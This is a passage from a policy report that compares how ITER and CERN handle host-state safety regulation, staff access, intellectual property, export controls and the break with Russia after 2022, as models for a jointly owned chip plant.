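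ITER Organization's *Tokamak assembly hold point* described such requests as a normal part of licensing the first machine of its kind. Despite the ban on welding, crews lowered the first module into the pit that May and planned to repair its misshapen sector there. Barabaschi said in World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* that the cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shield then meant the module had to be removed.

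ASN was therefore right to worry about the sectors, though it was the pipes that forced the removal. The refusal probably added little delay, because the repairs would have stopped assembly for nearly two years anyway.

The ITER Organization restarted assembly partly by changing the order of the work. It had planned to weld the sectors in groups of three. Under the new plan, Becoulet explained, crews put all nine in the pit before welding them together. This let them keep installing modules while postponing the welding, which is irreversible.

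The organisation also proposed to prove the machine's safety in stages, using what it learns in each phase of operation to justify the next. It had found it difficult to make a convincing case in advance for the machine's whole lifetime. ASNR, which replaced ASN in 2025, reported that assembly of the vessel still needed its permission at the end of that year and that the ITER Organization planned to apply in 2026. Crews cannot weld the ring until ASNR approves. ASNR also criticised the organisation for paying too little attention to the effects of its many design changes.

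ASNR has been flexible about rules that made little sense for a fusion machine. In March 2025, the ITER Organization asked it to exempt ITER's vacuum vessel from French rules for nuclear pressure equipment (ASNR, 2026). The rules were based on experience with ordinary nuclear reactors, where pressure puts the greatest load on the equipment. ITER's vessel has to withstand mainly electromagnetic forces, as the American Nuclear Society's *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* explained, and ASNR granted the exemption. The ITER Organization reported that the ITER Council welcomed the decision in June 2026 because it would save time and money.

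This record is fairly reassuring. The host country's regulator stopped the most important step in a project worth billions of euros, but it gave detailed technical reasons that engineers from the other Members could check. There is no sign that France was using safety as an excuse. However, France and Euratom had strong reasons to want ITER to succeed, so the episode is weak evidence of how a host would behave if it wanted a plant to close.

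Chip plants use toxic and flammable gases, so their hosts would also have good reasons to inspect them and sometimes to shut them down. The other owners would need to know quickly whether safety was the real reason for a shutdown. They could ask the host to explain its reasons in writing, as ASN did, and to let a standing panel of engineers visit the plant within a few days to examine the evidence.

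### CERN's two hosts

CERN's main site was originally in Switzerland, and a Franco-Swiss convention of 1965 allowed it to expand into France. CERN has had a headquarters agreement with Switzerland since 1955 and a separate agreement on its legal status in France since 1965.

For decades CERN had separate radiation safety agreements with France and Switzerland, so different rules applied to parts of the same accelerator on opposite sides of the border. In a proposal to its Council, the laboratory set out a three-way agreement that would replace them with a single system (CERN, 2010).

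| | ITER | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | French law | CERN's own rules, which the French and Swiss authorities certify as giving equivalent protection |
| Inspections | Five to ten nuclear safety inspections a year, plus extra ones after problems | Visits by either or both hosts on agreed dates, plus extra ones if needed |
| Stopping operation | France can order it in an emergency | Either host can ask for it to protect its own security |
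| Disputes with a host | Arbitration if either side asks | The Council's president tries to settle them, then a single arbitrator decides |

The three parties meet at least twice a year. They divide CERN's radioactive waste fairly between the two countries, taking account of how much there is and how dangerous it is. Each country also takes account of the other's import and export permits for radioactive materials.

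CERN's system would suit a chip plant better than ITER's. A plant that wrote its own safety rules could design them around its security needs, for example by deciding in advance how firefighters would enter a room containing photomasks. The host could still refuse to certify unsafe rules. Under ITER's system, the host can change the safety rules by changing its own law.

Having two hosts also makes a takeover less attractive. The LHC's tunnel crosses the border, so if France seized its side, it would have only part of a ring that could not work without the rest. The CERN convention lets the Council move the organisation's official seat from Geneva by a two-thirds vote, but only to another of its own laboratories, and the tunnel would remain in France and Switzerland.

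France and Switzerland each keep the power to stop CERN's accelerator, even though they share the role of host. Their three-way agreement with CERN preserves each government's right to take measures for its own security, which may include asking CERN to suspend operation. Since the accelerator works as a single machine, trouble with either host could halt all of it. France and Switzerland are also friendly neighbours, so CERN's experience is limited evidence of how a facility would fare with two hosts that distrust each other.

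A chip plant with its mask workshop in one country and its wafer production in another would have the same weakness, because either host could stop the supply of chips. Two complete plants in different countries would protect the supply much better, because if one host closed its plant, the other plant could keep working. This would cost roughly twice as much, and both sides would have to provide inspectors for both plants.

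### Visas, customs and police

A host can obstruct a facility without breaking into it or closing it, by making it hard for staff to enter or live in the country. ITER staff do not need French work or residence permits, but they do need a special identity card from the French authorities. ITER's Members have agreed to make it easier for staff to enter, stay in and leave their countries. This helps with ordinary delays, but it does not oblige them to admit every engineer another Member chooses. CERN's convention is weaker still. Member States are to help people move between them, but their laws on entry and residence continue to apply.

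If the host of a chip plant delayed visas for one side's inspectors, that side could soon have nobody watching some of the machines. A treaty could set a short deadline for visas and require the plant to stop sensitive work whenever either side's inspectors were missing, so that the host would gain nothing by keeping them out.

At least once a year, the ITER Organization must also send France a list of all its staff and the family members who live with them. The list is useful for issuing cards, but at a chip plant, the host's intelligence service could use it to identify people to approach. The owners could reduce the danger by choosing a host that had no stake in their rivalry, but they would still have to give it the names of people living in its territory.

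Customs officers have less freedom. The ITER Organization pays no duties on goods for its official work, and the usual bans on imports and exports do not apply to them, except for restrictions that fit the treaty's rules on safety and on preventing the spread of weapons. Some problems at the border have remained, and the EU has needed exemptions from its own sanctions to keep Russia participating. For a chip plant, a delay at customs would also be a security problem, because a machine waiting in a warehouse is easier to tamper with. Inspectors from both sides would have to stay with it until it reached the plant.

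The police cannot normally enter ITER's buildings without consent, but the organisation must cooperate with them, and the Headquarters Agreement presumes consent if there is a fire or a similar emergency. That is sensible at a nuclear site, but at a chip plant a false alarm could let the host's agents into a room they could never otherwise enter. The owners would have to let firefighters in, but they could require jointly controlled cameras to keep recording during an emergency, and afterwards treat every mask, key and unfinished wafer in the room as possibly tampered with.

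## Intellectual property, trade secrets and export controls

ITER's Members share most of what they invent for the project, free of charge, for use in publicly funded fusion research. A company can still keep the trade secrets it already had, and a government can refuse to send anything its export laws forbid.

### Who may use an invention

An annex to the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* distinguishes generated intellectual property, which people create while carrying out the project, from background intellectual property, which they already had or developed outside it. Either kind can include patents, as well as trade secrets that the owner has documented and kept confidential.

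Whoever creates generated property can own it. Suppose engineers in India had invented a better way to weld steel while building ITER's cryostat. Indian law would decide whether their company or the government owned the method, and the owner could patent it in any country. But India would have to give the ITER Organization and the other Members a free, irrevocable licence to use the method in publicly funded fusion research. A foreign company that wanted the method for a commercial fusion plant could get a licence through its own government. The owner could charge for this licence, but would have to offer terms at least as good as those it gave other customers. For uses outside fusion, the annex only encourages the owner to make a deal.

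The ITER Organization owns whatever its staff invent, including staff on loan from a Member, and licenses it to all seven Members on similar terms. This rule is useful for a plant with crews from several countries because nobody has to work out which country's engineer had the idea.

Background intellectual property stays with its owner. If a component contains patented technology that ITER needs, the other Members get a free licence for public fusion research, but they can sublicense it only to research institutes and universities.

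Background trade secrets have much stronger protection. The ITER Organization may use them free of charge to build, operate, maintain and repair the machine, but it must keep them confidential and pay for any damage caused by misusing them. The other Members have no right to see them. The supplier's government only has to use its "best efforts" to offer those Members a paid licence or the finished item, on terms as good as other customers get.

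This exception covers only background secrets, so it gives companies a reason to describe a new invention as an old secret. Contractors therefore have to declare their background property while they are negotiating a contract, according to ITER's *Intellectual property*. Fusion for Energy's *Guide to filling in the background declaration* explains that Europe's Domestic Agency compares this declaration with another one at the end of the contract. Agencies and contractors also record their declarations in a shared database, and specialists from every agency have met each year since 2009, according to Takano (2016), in *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property*. These measures make it harder to relabel an invention afterwards, but the other Members can't easily check a claim about a secret they aren't allowed to see.

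### The rules applied to one pump

Suppose a Japanese company makes a vacuum pump for ITER. Before signing the contract, it had patented the pump's rotor and developed a secret recipe for the rotor's coating. While working on the contract, its engineers invented a new seal. ITER needs the rotor, the recipe and the seal.

| Who wants to use it | New seal | Patented rotor | Secret coating |
|---|---|---|---|
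| ITER Organization, to run and repair the machine | Free | Free | Free, but in confidence |
| American laboratory doing public fusion research | Free | Free | Japan must try to offer a paid licence or the coated part |
| Chinese company building a commercial fusion plant | Licence on the same terms as other customers | Japan must try to offer the part or a licence | Japan must try to offer the part or a licence |
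| Maker of aircraft engines | Only if the owner agrees | Only if the owner agrees | Only if the owner agrees |

The American laboratory could study the drawings of the seal and copy the seal for its own experiments. It could copy the rotor too, but without the coating, because only the ITER Organization would see the coating's recipe. The laboratory might therefore end up buying the whole pump from Japan.

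The ITER Organization's staff come from all seven Members, however, so a Russian or Chinese engineer might read the recipe while repairing the pump. If that engineer passed it on, the Japanese company could ask the Organization for damages. The money would come from a budget that Japan helps to fund, and it would not make the recipe secret again.

*~9% for 100% of ITER technology and science*, from US ITER, the office that manages the American contribution, describes a very good bargain. The title exaggerates, because the 100% does not include trade secrets that suppliers already had. The legal requirement is narrower than the title suggests. Under the U.S. Code (2014), the United States may take part in ITER only if the agreement guarantees it full access to all the data the project generates, which covers experimental results but not the recipe for a coating.

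The owners of a chip plant could copy the rules for generated intellectual property with few changes. The exception for trade secrets would be a serious problem, because a government looking for a hidden circuit needs to know how the supplier made the part, whereas a laboratory that needs a pump can manage with a right to buy one.

### Peaceful use and national export laws

Article 20 of the ITER treaty requires the Members to use anything they receive or generate through the project "solely for peaceful purposes". They may not pass it to anyone else for use in nuclear weapons or for any other non-peaceful purpose. France will remain bound by the article after it takes over the site for decommissioning.

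The ban in Article 20 does not cover technology that a Member developed independently. If Russia used superconducting wire in a weapon, the other Members would have to show that the wire or the method of making it came from ITER. The article gives them no right to inspect Russian factories and sets no penalty. They could only ask Russia for consultations and then try mediation.

Article 20 also says that nothing in the treaty requires a Member to transfer material, equipment or technology contrary to its export-control laws. *Export Control* (Maas, 2013), a slide deck by the ITER Organization's contact person on the subject, concludes that the article "acknowledges the primacy" of those laws.

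Each Member writes its own export laws and decides on its own licences, so any Member can block a transfer on its own. If Japan's government refused a licence because it considered the coating on the pump too sensitive to export, Japan would not be breaking the treaty by failing to deliver the pump. The other six Members could not outvote it, and they would need its consent to give the job to another supplier. Japan would lose the credit for the pump, but ITER would have to wait or do without the pump.

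The Members need a unanimous Council vote to propose that international bodies add an ITER technology to their control lists. A Member that loses such a vote can still restrict the technology under its own law.

An owner of a chip plant could use a similar clause to stop production lawfully by refusing a licence for a single spare part. The treaty could exempt the plant from the owners' export controls, but their legislatures would then have to give up a power they value most when relations are bad, and might refuse to ratify the treaty.

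### Export controls in practice

The ITER Organization feared early on that customs might block an item on its way to France, so Maas spent months comparing the machine's parts with the Members' control lists, according to ITER's *Anything to declare?* A working group of about twenty representatives of governments, Domestic Agencies and export-control authorities met to coordinate their policies. The group had no power over licences, and Maas noted that it would not interfere with a Member's own procedures.

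Export controls created a good deal of paperwork for ITER, even when they did not stop anything. By December 2013, the ITER Organization had issued 20 end-user certificates, in which the recipient of controlled goods states what it will use them for. It had also received about 6,000 documents in more than 100 submissions.

American export rules show how a government can take part while keeping control of what it shares. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ITER Export Control Awareness Information* (2012) told suppliers that published designs were free of export controls, but that design improvements and manufacturing know-how might not be. American laboratories had obtained licences to transfer technology to the ITER Organization, its partners and the partners' technical representatives. Some of these representatives had links to institutions of concern to the US Commerce Department, and dealing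 with them brought extra requirements.

The Commerce Department controlled at least one sensitive system fairly loosely. In October 2007, it classified equipment and technology for processing ITER's exhaust gas as EAR99, the category for goods that fall under its authority but are not on its control list. The system recovers unburnt deuterium and tritium, and countries can use tritium to make nuclear weapons more powerful. Anyone using the equipment to develop weapons would still need a licence.

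There is no well-documented case of export controls blocking a component for ITER. The nearest case is the delay to Russian parts after the invasion of Ukraine. Science|Business attributed that delay to the war and to sanctions on transport. Governments and companies rarely publicise a refused licence, so smaller problems may have gone unreported.

The way ITER's Members divided the work probably helped them avoid export control problems. Each government agreed in advance which parts to supply, and had little reason to promise parts that its own export office would refuse to release. Much of the basic design was also public before the treaty came into force. A chip plant would have neither advantage if it had to keep buying new equipment from whichever country made it.

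### CERN's security exception

CERN has less to protect than ITER because its convention bars military work and requires it to publish its results. ITER must also make its scientific results widely available, but it may first allow inventors a reasonable time to apply for patents.

Article III of CERN's convention requires Member States to help people and technical information move between them. But no state has to share information, or let others share it, if it "considers" that this would harm its security.

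The CERN convention gives a government more freedom than ITER's clause does. A Member of ITER must be able to cite an export-control law or related regulation, which other governments can usually read. A Member State of CERN can rely on its own judgement, and the convention doesn't require it to give reasons.

CERN's exception is narrower, though. It covers information in a state's possession, so Germany could keep a method of making magnets secret but could not stop CERN from publishing a measurement made with those magnets. Because CERN buys most of its equipment with cash, it can look for another supplier if a government withholds information.

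A chip plant could not work with a security exception as broad as CERN's. If an owner could withhold any design file as too sensitive, its rival could never be sure what was in the chips. The treaty would have to list the records that every owner must open to the others, and allow no exceptions for them.

### What China learned

China hoped to learn from ITER when it joined in 2003. Caixin's *In Depth* (2020) quoted Huo Yuping of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had argued for joining, on the government's reasons. The government expected the project to help with future power plants and wanted to train people so that China could be among the first countries to build its own fusion reactor.

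Some Chinese academicians opposed the plan because their country's fusion research was so weak. "What can elementary school students learn by going to college?" they wrote to the leadership. Huo pressed the government to spend as much on fusion research at home as it spent on ITER.

Officials on both sides say the plan worked. Luo Delong, the head of China's Domestic Agency, said Chinese scientists had hardly been heard at international fusion conferences before China joined. Bécoulet told Xinhua in July 2026 that China had started with extremely small laboratories and very little know-how and was now among the world leaders. He has worked with Chinese colleagues since 1991, so he is well placed to judge, but he has also received a Chinese state prize for scientific cooperation.

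The best evidence comes from the wire in ITER's magnets. Western Superconducting Technologies' *Introduction of WST* (2015) says the company was founded in Xi'an in February 2003 mainly to supply ITER. The company credits mass production of ITER wire with building up its technique and quality system. By 2015 it had also delivered about 100 tonnes of wire for medical scanners and was supplying two Chinese accelerator projects.

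The customer could check the product, which matters because a company's account of its own success is weak evidence. ITER required one type of wire to carry at least 339 amperes in a standard test, and the company reported results of 360 to 390. Ten samples of conductor made with its niobium-titanium wire had passed their qualification tests at SULTAN, a facility in Switzerland. ITER's *China completes its superconducting strand program* (2017) reports that Chinese industry went on to make about 65% of the niobium-titanium wire for ITER's poloidal field coils. The ITER Organization is unlikely to have put bad wire into magnets that are extremely hard to replace.

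It is less clear how much of this skill came from ITER. Western Superconducting Technologies' largest shareholder, an institute, had worked on niobium-titanium since 1965, and the company says the institute's wire set a world record in 1980. The Chinese thus already knew how to make good wire, but ITER gave them a large order, strict specifications and contact with foreign suppliers, which helped them make it by the tonne. Arnaud Devred, an official in ITER's magnet division, recalled at a ceremony in Xi'an that the products, workshops, equipment and people had all been new at the start.

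China has since moved on to more ambitious machines of its own. Nuclear Engineering International reported that BEST, a tokamak in Hefei, is entering final assembly, with a target completion date of 2027. Its designers want it to produce five times as much energy as it consumes. ITER is not due to begin deuterium–tritium operation until 2039. China's domestic spending, which Huo wanted to match its spending on ITER, must explain part of this progress, but nobody can precisely separate its effect from that of participating in ITER.

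### What Russia and the others learned

In Russia, too, the clearest claim concerns superconductors. *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长* (2026), published by the Russian state agency Sputnik, cites reports that ITER's greatest benefit was the creation of a Russian industry for superconducting materials. It gives no figures and does not say who made the reports.

Other sources support part of the claim. Before ITER, the world made no more than 15 tonnes of niobium-tin wire a year, according to ITER's *How niobium-tin came out of the niche*. The toroidal field magnets needed 420 tonnes, according to Western Superconducting Technologies, so Russia's 19.3% share came to about 81 tonnes, or more than five years of the world's earlier output. Russia must therefore have built up production on an industrial scale. These figures don't show whether the industry has since found enough customers to survive without ITER. JASTEC,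 a Japanese maker of the same wire, once said that ITER accounted for half of its production.

The United States has been just as eager to learn from its partners. The *Report of the US ITER Research Program Research Needs Workshop* (2023) set the goal of acquiring "all knowledge of fusion technology, developed by all parties" and using it to design an American power plant. US ITER's *ITER Value* (2025) lists know-how, intellectual property and new supply chains among the benefits to American industry. But in January 2025, the Congressional Research Service still treated it as an open question whether ITER gave the United States a strategic advantage.

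On this evidence, the Members gained most from the parts they made themselves. The right to use one another's inventions matters less to a country without a factory that can build a working magnet from a drawing.

### Does ITER help rivals' armed forces?

Critics have long worried that fusion research could help countries build nuclear weapons. Gsponer and Hurni (2008) argued in their report *ITER* that work on magnetic fusion gives a country full access to large-scale tritium technology. They wrote at least part of the report before the Members chose France, when they expected Japan to host the machine. This worried them because Japan already had a large stock of plutonium.

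Hua, Desai and colleagues argued in *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) that fusion technology has very little value for weapons without major changes, and that ordinary export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses are enough. A large fusion plant could in theory make up to 20 kilograms of plutonium a week, but its operators would have to bring in about 500 tonnes of uranium. Fusion plants don't otherwise need uranium, so inspectors with simple detectors could notice the uranium within minutes. Two of the six authors worked for Helion, a fusion company that would benefit from lighter rules, but their physical argument does not depend on who employed them.

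The worry about nuclear weapons seems fairly weak for ITER. The machine was sited in France, which already had such weapons, as did Russia, China, India and the United States. These countries do not need ITER to learn about tritium. The worry is more serious for Members without nuclear weapons, but International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors already monitor nuclear material in Japan and South Korea.

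Another objection is harder to answer because it concerns ordinary military industry. In *The unpeaceful atom*, Lapenko (2026) pointed out that some of the Russian institutes working on ITER also work for Russia's defence sector. She argued that the project gives them advanced knowledge of superconductors, extreme cold and the control of complex physical processes, and that ITER's legal immunities make sanctions harder to enforce. Lapenko works for a Ukrainian think tank and was arguing for restrictions on Russia. She did not identify a weapon that had benefited from ITER.

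Her point about the institutes is still plausible. Oak Ridge's guidance shows that American officials were worried about some partners' institutions a decade before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Chinese wire maker also produces titanium for aircraft, but it is unclear from its slides whether any of it goes to the air force, and skill in making magnet wire may be of little use in that work. A company or institute can also gain money, equipment and trained staff from ITER without transferring any particular invention, and Article 20 does little to address this.

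Defenders of ITER can reply that the same skills have many civilian uses, such as medical scanners, and that the other Members receive Russia's components and free research licences for what Russia invents while making them. That is a reasonable exchange if the military benefit is small, as it probably is. But the benefit is difficult to measure, and the other Members cannot take it back, because Russia's engineers would still know how to make the wire if Russia left ITER.

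## How the two organisations handled political rupture

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, it was a Member of ITER and an outside partner of CERN. CERN ended its cooperation with Russian institutes on 30 November 2024. Russia is still a Member of ITER, and in June 2026 ITER's Director-General signed a new agreement with a Russian institute.

### Earlier tests

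CERN first formalised its work with Soviet institutes in 1967, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Soviet engineers were then finishing a proton accelerator near Serpukhov, south of Moscow, that would be the most powerful in the world for several years. CERN agreed to supply equipment for it, and in return European physicists could do experiments there.

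The next year, Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia, but the work at Serpukhov went ahead. CERN also kept working with Soviet physicists after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Ambrose (2022), writing for the American Physical Society, noted that CERN remained a place for dialogue with Soviet scientists throughout the Cold War.

Russian institutes later helped build the Large Hadron Collider's detectors. For the CMS detector, workers melted down more than a million brass shell casings from the Soviet Navy's Second World War stocks and machined the metal into parts, which reached CERN in 2002 and 2003.

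ITER's first serious test was about money. CORDIS's *Engineering design activities for the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER)* lists Euratom, Japan, Russia and the United States as the four parties to the agreement on ITER's engineering design. By 1998 the estimated cost of construction was about $10 billion, and Congress stopped paying for the American part of the design work. The other three parties carried on and designed a smaller machine at roughly half the cost. In January 2003 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would rejoin the project.

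Leaving ITER did the United States little harm. It missed four years of design work, then returned to a cheaper project. The other parties could manage without it because nobody had started making components. If it left today, the others would lack some of the magnet modules at the centre of the ring, unless the United States delivered them first.

The US Senate moved to pull out of ITER again in 2014 and 2015, without success, according to Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* (2022).

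### ITER's exemption from EU sanctions

The EU adopted a large package of sanctions on 8 April 2022, six weeks after the invasion. One article of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/576* (2022) banned EU, Euratom and national programmes from giving direct or indirect support to Russian bodies under state ownership or control. (The Council of the European Union represents the governments of EU countries and has no connection with the Councils of ITER and CERN.)

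This ban could have caused trouble for ITER. Euratom pays nearly half the cost of the machine, and Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, is responsible for Russia's share. On a strict reading, Euratom's money might have counted as indirect support for Rosatom. The regulation therefore exempts cooperation under the ITER Agreement by name, in the same line as intergovernmental space programmes.

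The exemption is in Article 5l of *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2014), the EU's main sanctions law on Russia, which is still in force. It applies only to the restrictions in that article. The April package also restricted contracts, ships and lorries, and ITER had much weaker protection from those bans.

| What the April 2022 package banned | Exception that might help ITER |
|---|---|
| Public support for Russian state bodies | Cooperation under the ITER Agreement, without any need for approval |
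| Public contracts with Russian companies | Civil nuclear work, if a national authority approves |
| Russian ships in EU ports | Goods "strictly necessary for the functioning of civil nuclear capabilities", if a national authority approves |
| Russian road hauliers in the EU | None for ITER or for civil nuclear goods |

A magnet for a machine years away from operating was not obviously "strictly necessary" for anything to function. *The Role of Nuclear Activities for Civil Purposes* (Grigolli and Piacentini, 2023) criticises the EU for never defining "civil nuclear capabilities" and for changing the wording from one article to the next. Several articles allow approval for the completion of civil nuclear facilities, which fits ITER better, but the article on ships does not.

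A company that relies on an automatic exception and misreads the law faces the penalty itself. If it gave a national authority accurate information and got approval, Grigolli and Piacentini expect the authority would bear most of the blame for a mistake. A cautious shipping company may therefore prefer an exception that needs approval, even though approval takes time.

The owners of a chip plant would need separate sanctions exemptions for its money, contracts, ships, lorries and bank transfers, because they could not rely on a single general exemption. Ideally, they would secure these before a crisis, when it is much easier to get a legislature to help a rival's engineers.

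### The American decision

On 11 June 2022 the White House announced that the United States would wind down research ties with institutions and individuals affiliated with the Russian government. The policy covered federally funded projects. According to Ambrose, it generally banned new partnerships but allowed those begun before the invasion to finish. Universities and other non-government organisations could decide for themselves.

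The policy also exempted partnerships required by binding international agreements, so it did not apply to ITER. A White House spokesperson said ITER had no provision for expelling a member.

The United States could have left ITER, but it would still have owed its full share of construction while Russia remained a member. Withdrawing would therefore have hurt the United States more than Russia.

### The magnet that could not find a ship

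The ring-shaped magnet that Russia built for ITER weighs about 200 tonnes and goes at the top of the machine. It was due to leave St Petersburg for Marseille in May 2022, but on 16 April the EU had closed its ports to Russian-flagged ships and to any that had switched from the Russian flag since the invasion.

No government had forbidden the magnet's delivery, and the ban still allowed a foreign ship to carry it. But Science|Business (2022) reported that several of the world's largest shipping lines had stopped serving Russian ports, and that it took until November to find a ship and set sail. The magnet left about six months late.

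Deliveries by land were also disrupted. In July 2022 Leonardo Biagioni, a finance official at Fusion for Energy, Europe's Domestic Agency, said some shipments from Russia were suspended because nobody could find a way to move them. He thought this would most likely delay the project. An ITER spokesman replied that the war had had "remarkably little effect" and that he saw no issues with shipping the magnet.

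The spokesman was too optimistic about the magnet, which did not leave for another four months. He was more accurate about the lorries, which kept delivering electrical equipment throughout 2022, though some of it came weeks late.

That November, the European Court of Auditors warned that Russia's role created a risk of further delays and higher costs. ITER answered that the magnet's late departure would not hold up the project because crews would not install it for several years. ITER has mostly been proved right. The misshapen vessel sectors and cracked pipes stopped assembly that same month, and the official reasons for the 2024 schedule change do not include Russian deliveries.

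Private fusion companies had no treaty or special exemption to help them. Sanctions disrupted shipments from a Moscow supplier to Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company building its own tokamak, according to an Axios report that Science|Business cited.

ITER got through 2022 largely because it had time to spare. A fab that runs every day would have much less, and a missing spare part could stop it within days. Sanctions also affect payments, as when Russia's bank transfer to ITER failed in December 2024.

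### Russia's place in ITER since 2024

Barabaschi, ITER's Director-General, visited a research centre in Troitsk, near Moscow, in October 2024. He admitted the project faced a "rough sea" but said it would continue, and compared it to a marathon in which a runner can slow down but must keep going, according to AFP's *Fusion project with Russia faces 'rough sea'* (2024).

In May 2025 three centre-right members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission what it planned to do about Russia's participation, according to the KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research institute. One of them, Teodorescu Måwe, called Russia's membership deeply problematic in *Russia's involvement in ITER* (2025), but wrote that excluding one party was impossible in practice without endangering the whole project.

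Dan Jørgensen, the EU's energy commissioner, confirmed in July that the EU could not exclude Russia from ITER. He said that only Moscow could decide to leave, but that its influence was "minimised", according to a Euractiv summary in Ground News' *EU says it can't kick Russia out of flagship nuclear fusion project*.

Russia has only one of the nine votes on ITER's annual budget, but it can block any decision that needs unanimity, including the choice of Director-General. The number of Russians on ITER's staff has risen by about three-quarters since 2020.

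Russia does not appear to have used its veto to retaliate for sanctions. It had a good opportunity in 2023, when Britain, one of Ukraine's main supporters, was looking for a way to stay involved in ITER after deciding not to rejoin Euratom's research programme. Any new formal relationship would have needed Russia's agreement, as Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023) pointed out. The ITER Council approved including British staff that year.

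Rosatom said in February 2026 that it was still delivering equipment to ITER. Russia's participation keeps coming up in the European Parliament, so a report of Rosatom's statement on the Russian site www1.ru (2026) was wrong to say that, despite "all the political storms", nobody was questioning it. In its review of the 2024 accounts, summarised in *Discharge 2024*, the Parliament listed Russia's continued participation among its concerns and asked for strict enforcement of sanctions, including on components for the parts that Europe supplies.

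ITER's management has nevertheless moved closer to Russian institutions. On 4 June 2026 Barabaschi signed a cooperation agreement in St Petersburg with the Kurchatov Institute, where Soviet physicists assembled the first tokamak in 1954. According to ITER (2026), the agreement covers scientific information exchange, joint research, training for young scientists and engineers, and joint supervision of doctoral students. The institute also gave Barabaschi an honorary doctorate.

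The ITER treaty entitles Russia to its seat and its share of the work, but it did not oblige Barabaschi to sign a separate agreement with the Kurchatov Institute. The agreement's content is ordinary, since other Members' institutes also train students with ITER, but signing it was still a friendly gesture towards a Russian state institute in the fifth year of the war.

The institute's president, Mikhail Kovalchuk, went further in December, telling a science congress in St Petersburg that Russia had agreed to take up "a whole range" of posts in ITER's management, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti. He did not say which posts or who had agreed to this. ITER's account of the June agreement mentions no management posts. The Council decides on senior staff, and Russia could not win a vote there alone. Kovalchuk may have been describing an ambition, or a private understanding that the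 other Members have yet to approve.

Bécoulet, ITER's deputy director-general, told the Russian news agency TASS at the same congress that ITER could not do without Russia, and that the project would get stuck and stop if the Russian deliveries it was expecting did not arrive (Век, *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты*, 2026). He named parts for the divertor, the first wall, the microwave heating and the measuring systems. Some large components had arrived, and others were on the way or still to come.

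### CERN's gradual break with Russia

CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. Observers have no vote, so this had little effect on research. Later that month the Council also suspended the observer status of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna.

Most of CERN's cooperation with Russia rested on a five-year agreement that ran until 30 November 2024. In June 2022 CERN said it intended to let the agreement expire. The Council could have acted sooner, but waiting gave the experiments more than two years to prepare and gave the Council time to change its mind if the war ended.

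The teams running the experiments argued among themselves about whether to name Russian institutes on joint papers. In spring 2023 they decided to leave the institutes out of their author lists.

In December 2023 the Council made the final decision not to renew Russia's agreement. Such agreements renew automatically for another five years unless one side gives written notice at least six months before the end (CERN, 2023). If the Council had done nothing, Russia's agreement would have continued until late 2029.

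Belarus, which had let Russia use its territory for the invasion, had a similar agreement that ran until 27 June 2024. Notice was therefore due by 27 December 2023, and the Council decided shortly before then. It ended both agreements on the dates they would otherwise have renewed.

CERN applied the ban to institutions, so a Russian physicist employed by a German university could keep working with CERN. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia had worked with CERN before the invasion, according to Physics Today. Several hundred belonged to JINR, which kept its own agreement. Many of the others lived near CERN and would lose their visas when their institutes' ties with CERN ended.

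Colleagues spent two and a half years helping these people find new employers, giving priority to those essential for running the accelerator or the experiments. Joachim Mnich, CERN's research director, said they also identified a few dozen who could not go home or did not want to, some because they had signed statements against the Russian government. By the end of November 2024, about 90 had found posts in Europe or the United States, and a much smaller number were still looking.

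CERN also made the break easier for others. Departing scientists would stay on the author lists of papers for a year, as anyone who leaves an experiment does. About 100 doctoral students had to leave, but they could use CERN's data for another year to finish their theses.

CERN and its partners also had to replace Russia's money and equipment. Russia had been due to pay 2.3 million Swiss francs a year towards maintaining and operating the experiments, and to contribute equipment and work worth 50 million francs for upgrades over several years. By comparison, CERN's purchases averaged more than 50 million francs a month in 2025.

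Know-how was harder to replace than money. Stéphane Willocq, the incoming spokesperson of the ATLAS experiment, said its scientists were handing over tasks from Russian institutes to other institutes in the collaboration. Mnich thought the handovers had worked in most cases but said there might be exceptions "where science will suffer".

The slow exit CERN allowed was humane and protected the experiments. A similar exit would be dangerous at a chip plant, because engineers who knew they had to leave in two years would have time to copy files and little reason to protect the plant. An immediate exit would be safer for the plant's secrets but might leave nobody who knew how to run some of the machines. The owners could reduce both dangers by training a second crew for every important machine from the start.

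### The exception for JINR

JINR's agreement with CERN remained in force. JINR has 16 member countries, mostly in eastern Europe and Asia, and the war did not change its legal status as an international organisation. But it is in Russia, and Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on ATLAS, told Physics Today that Russia provides nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its employees. She also said that JINR works with at least 78 Russian institutes sanctioned for acquiring, or trying to acquire, items for the Russian military. President Vladimir Putin visited JINR in June 2024 for a meeting on defence and security.

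CERN limited its cooperation with JINR to existing projects and the scientists already involved in them. Sasha Glazov, a physicist from Dubna who now works in Hamburg, said this was hardest on young physicists. As a student, he had found a joint CERN–JINR summer school inspiring. Without such chances, he said, they may turn to China or use their skills in ways that help the Russian military.

If the restrictions stay, the partnership will shrink as people retire, without CERN having to end it. Supporters see the partnership as a way to maintain communication, which Hannes Jung, a retired physicist who helped found the Science4Peace Forum after the invasion, called positive. Gerson Sher, a former official of the US National Science Foundation, disagreed. He had spent fifty years promoting scientific ties with the Soviet Union and its successors, but thought CERN should boycott JINR if JINR's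 scientists were discussing with Putin how to help the war effort.

CERN's agreement with JINR was still active in December 2024, and CERN does not appear to have ended it since. Lapenko's article of January 2026 draws on a paper by her employer, the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group. In the paper's summary, the group lists the continued participation of JINR scientists as a security risk and asks CERN to stop working with them.

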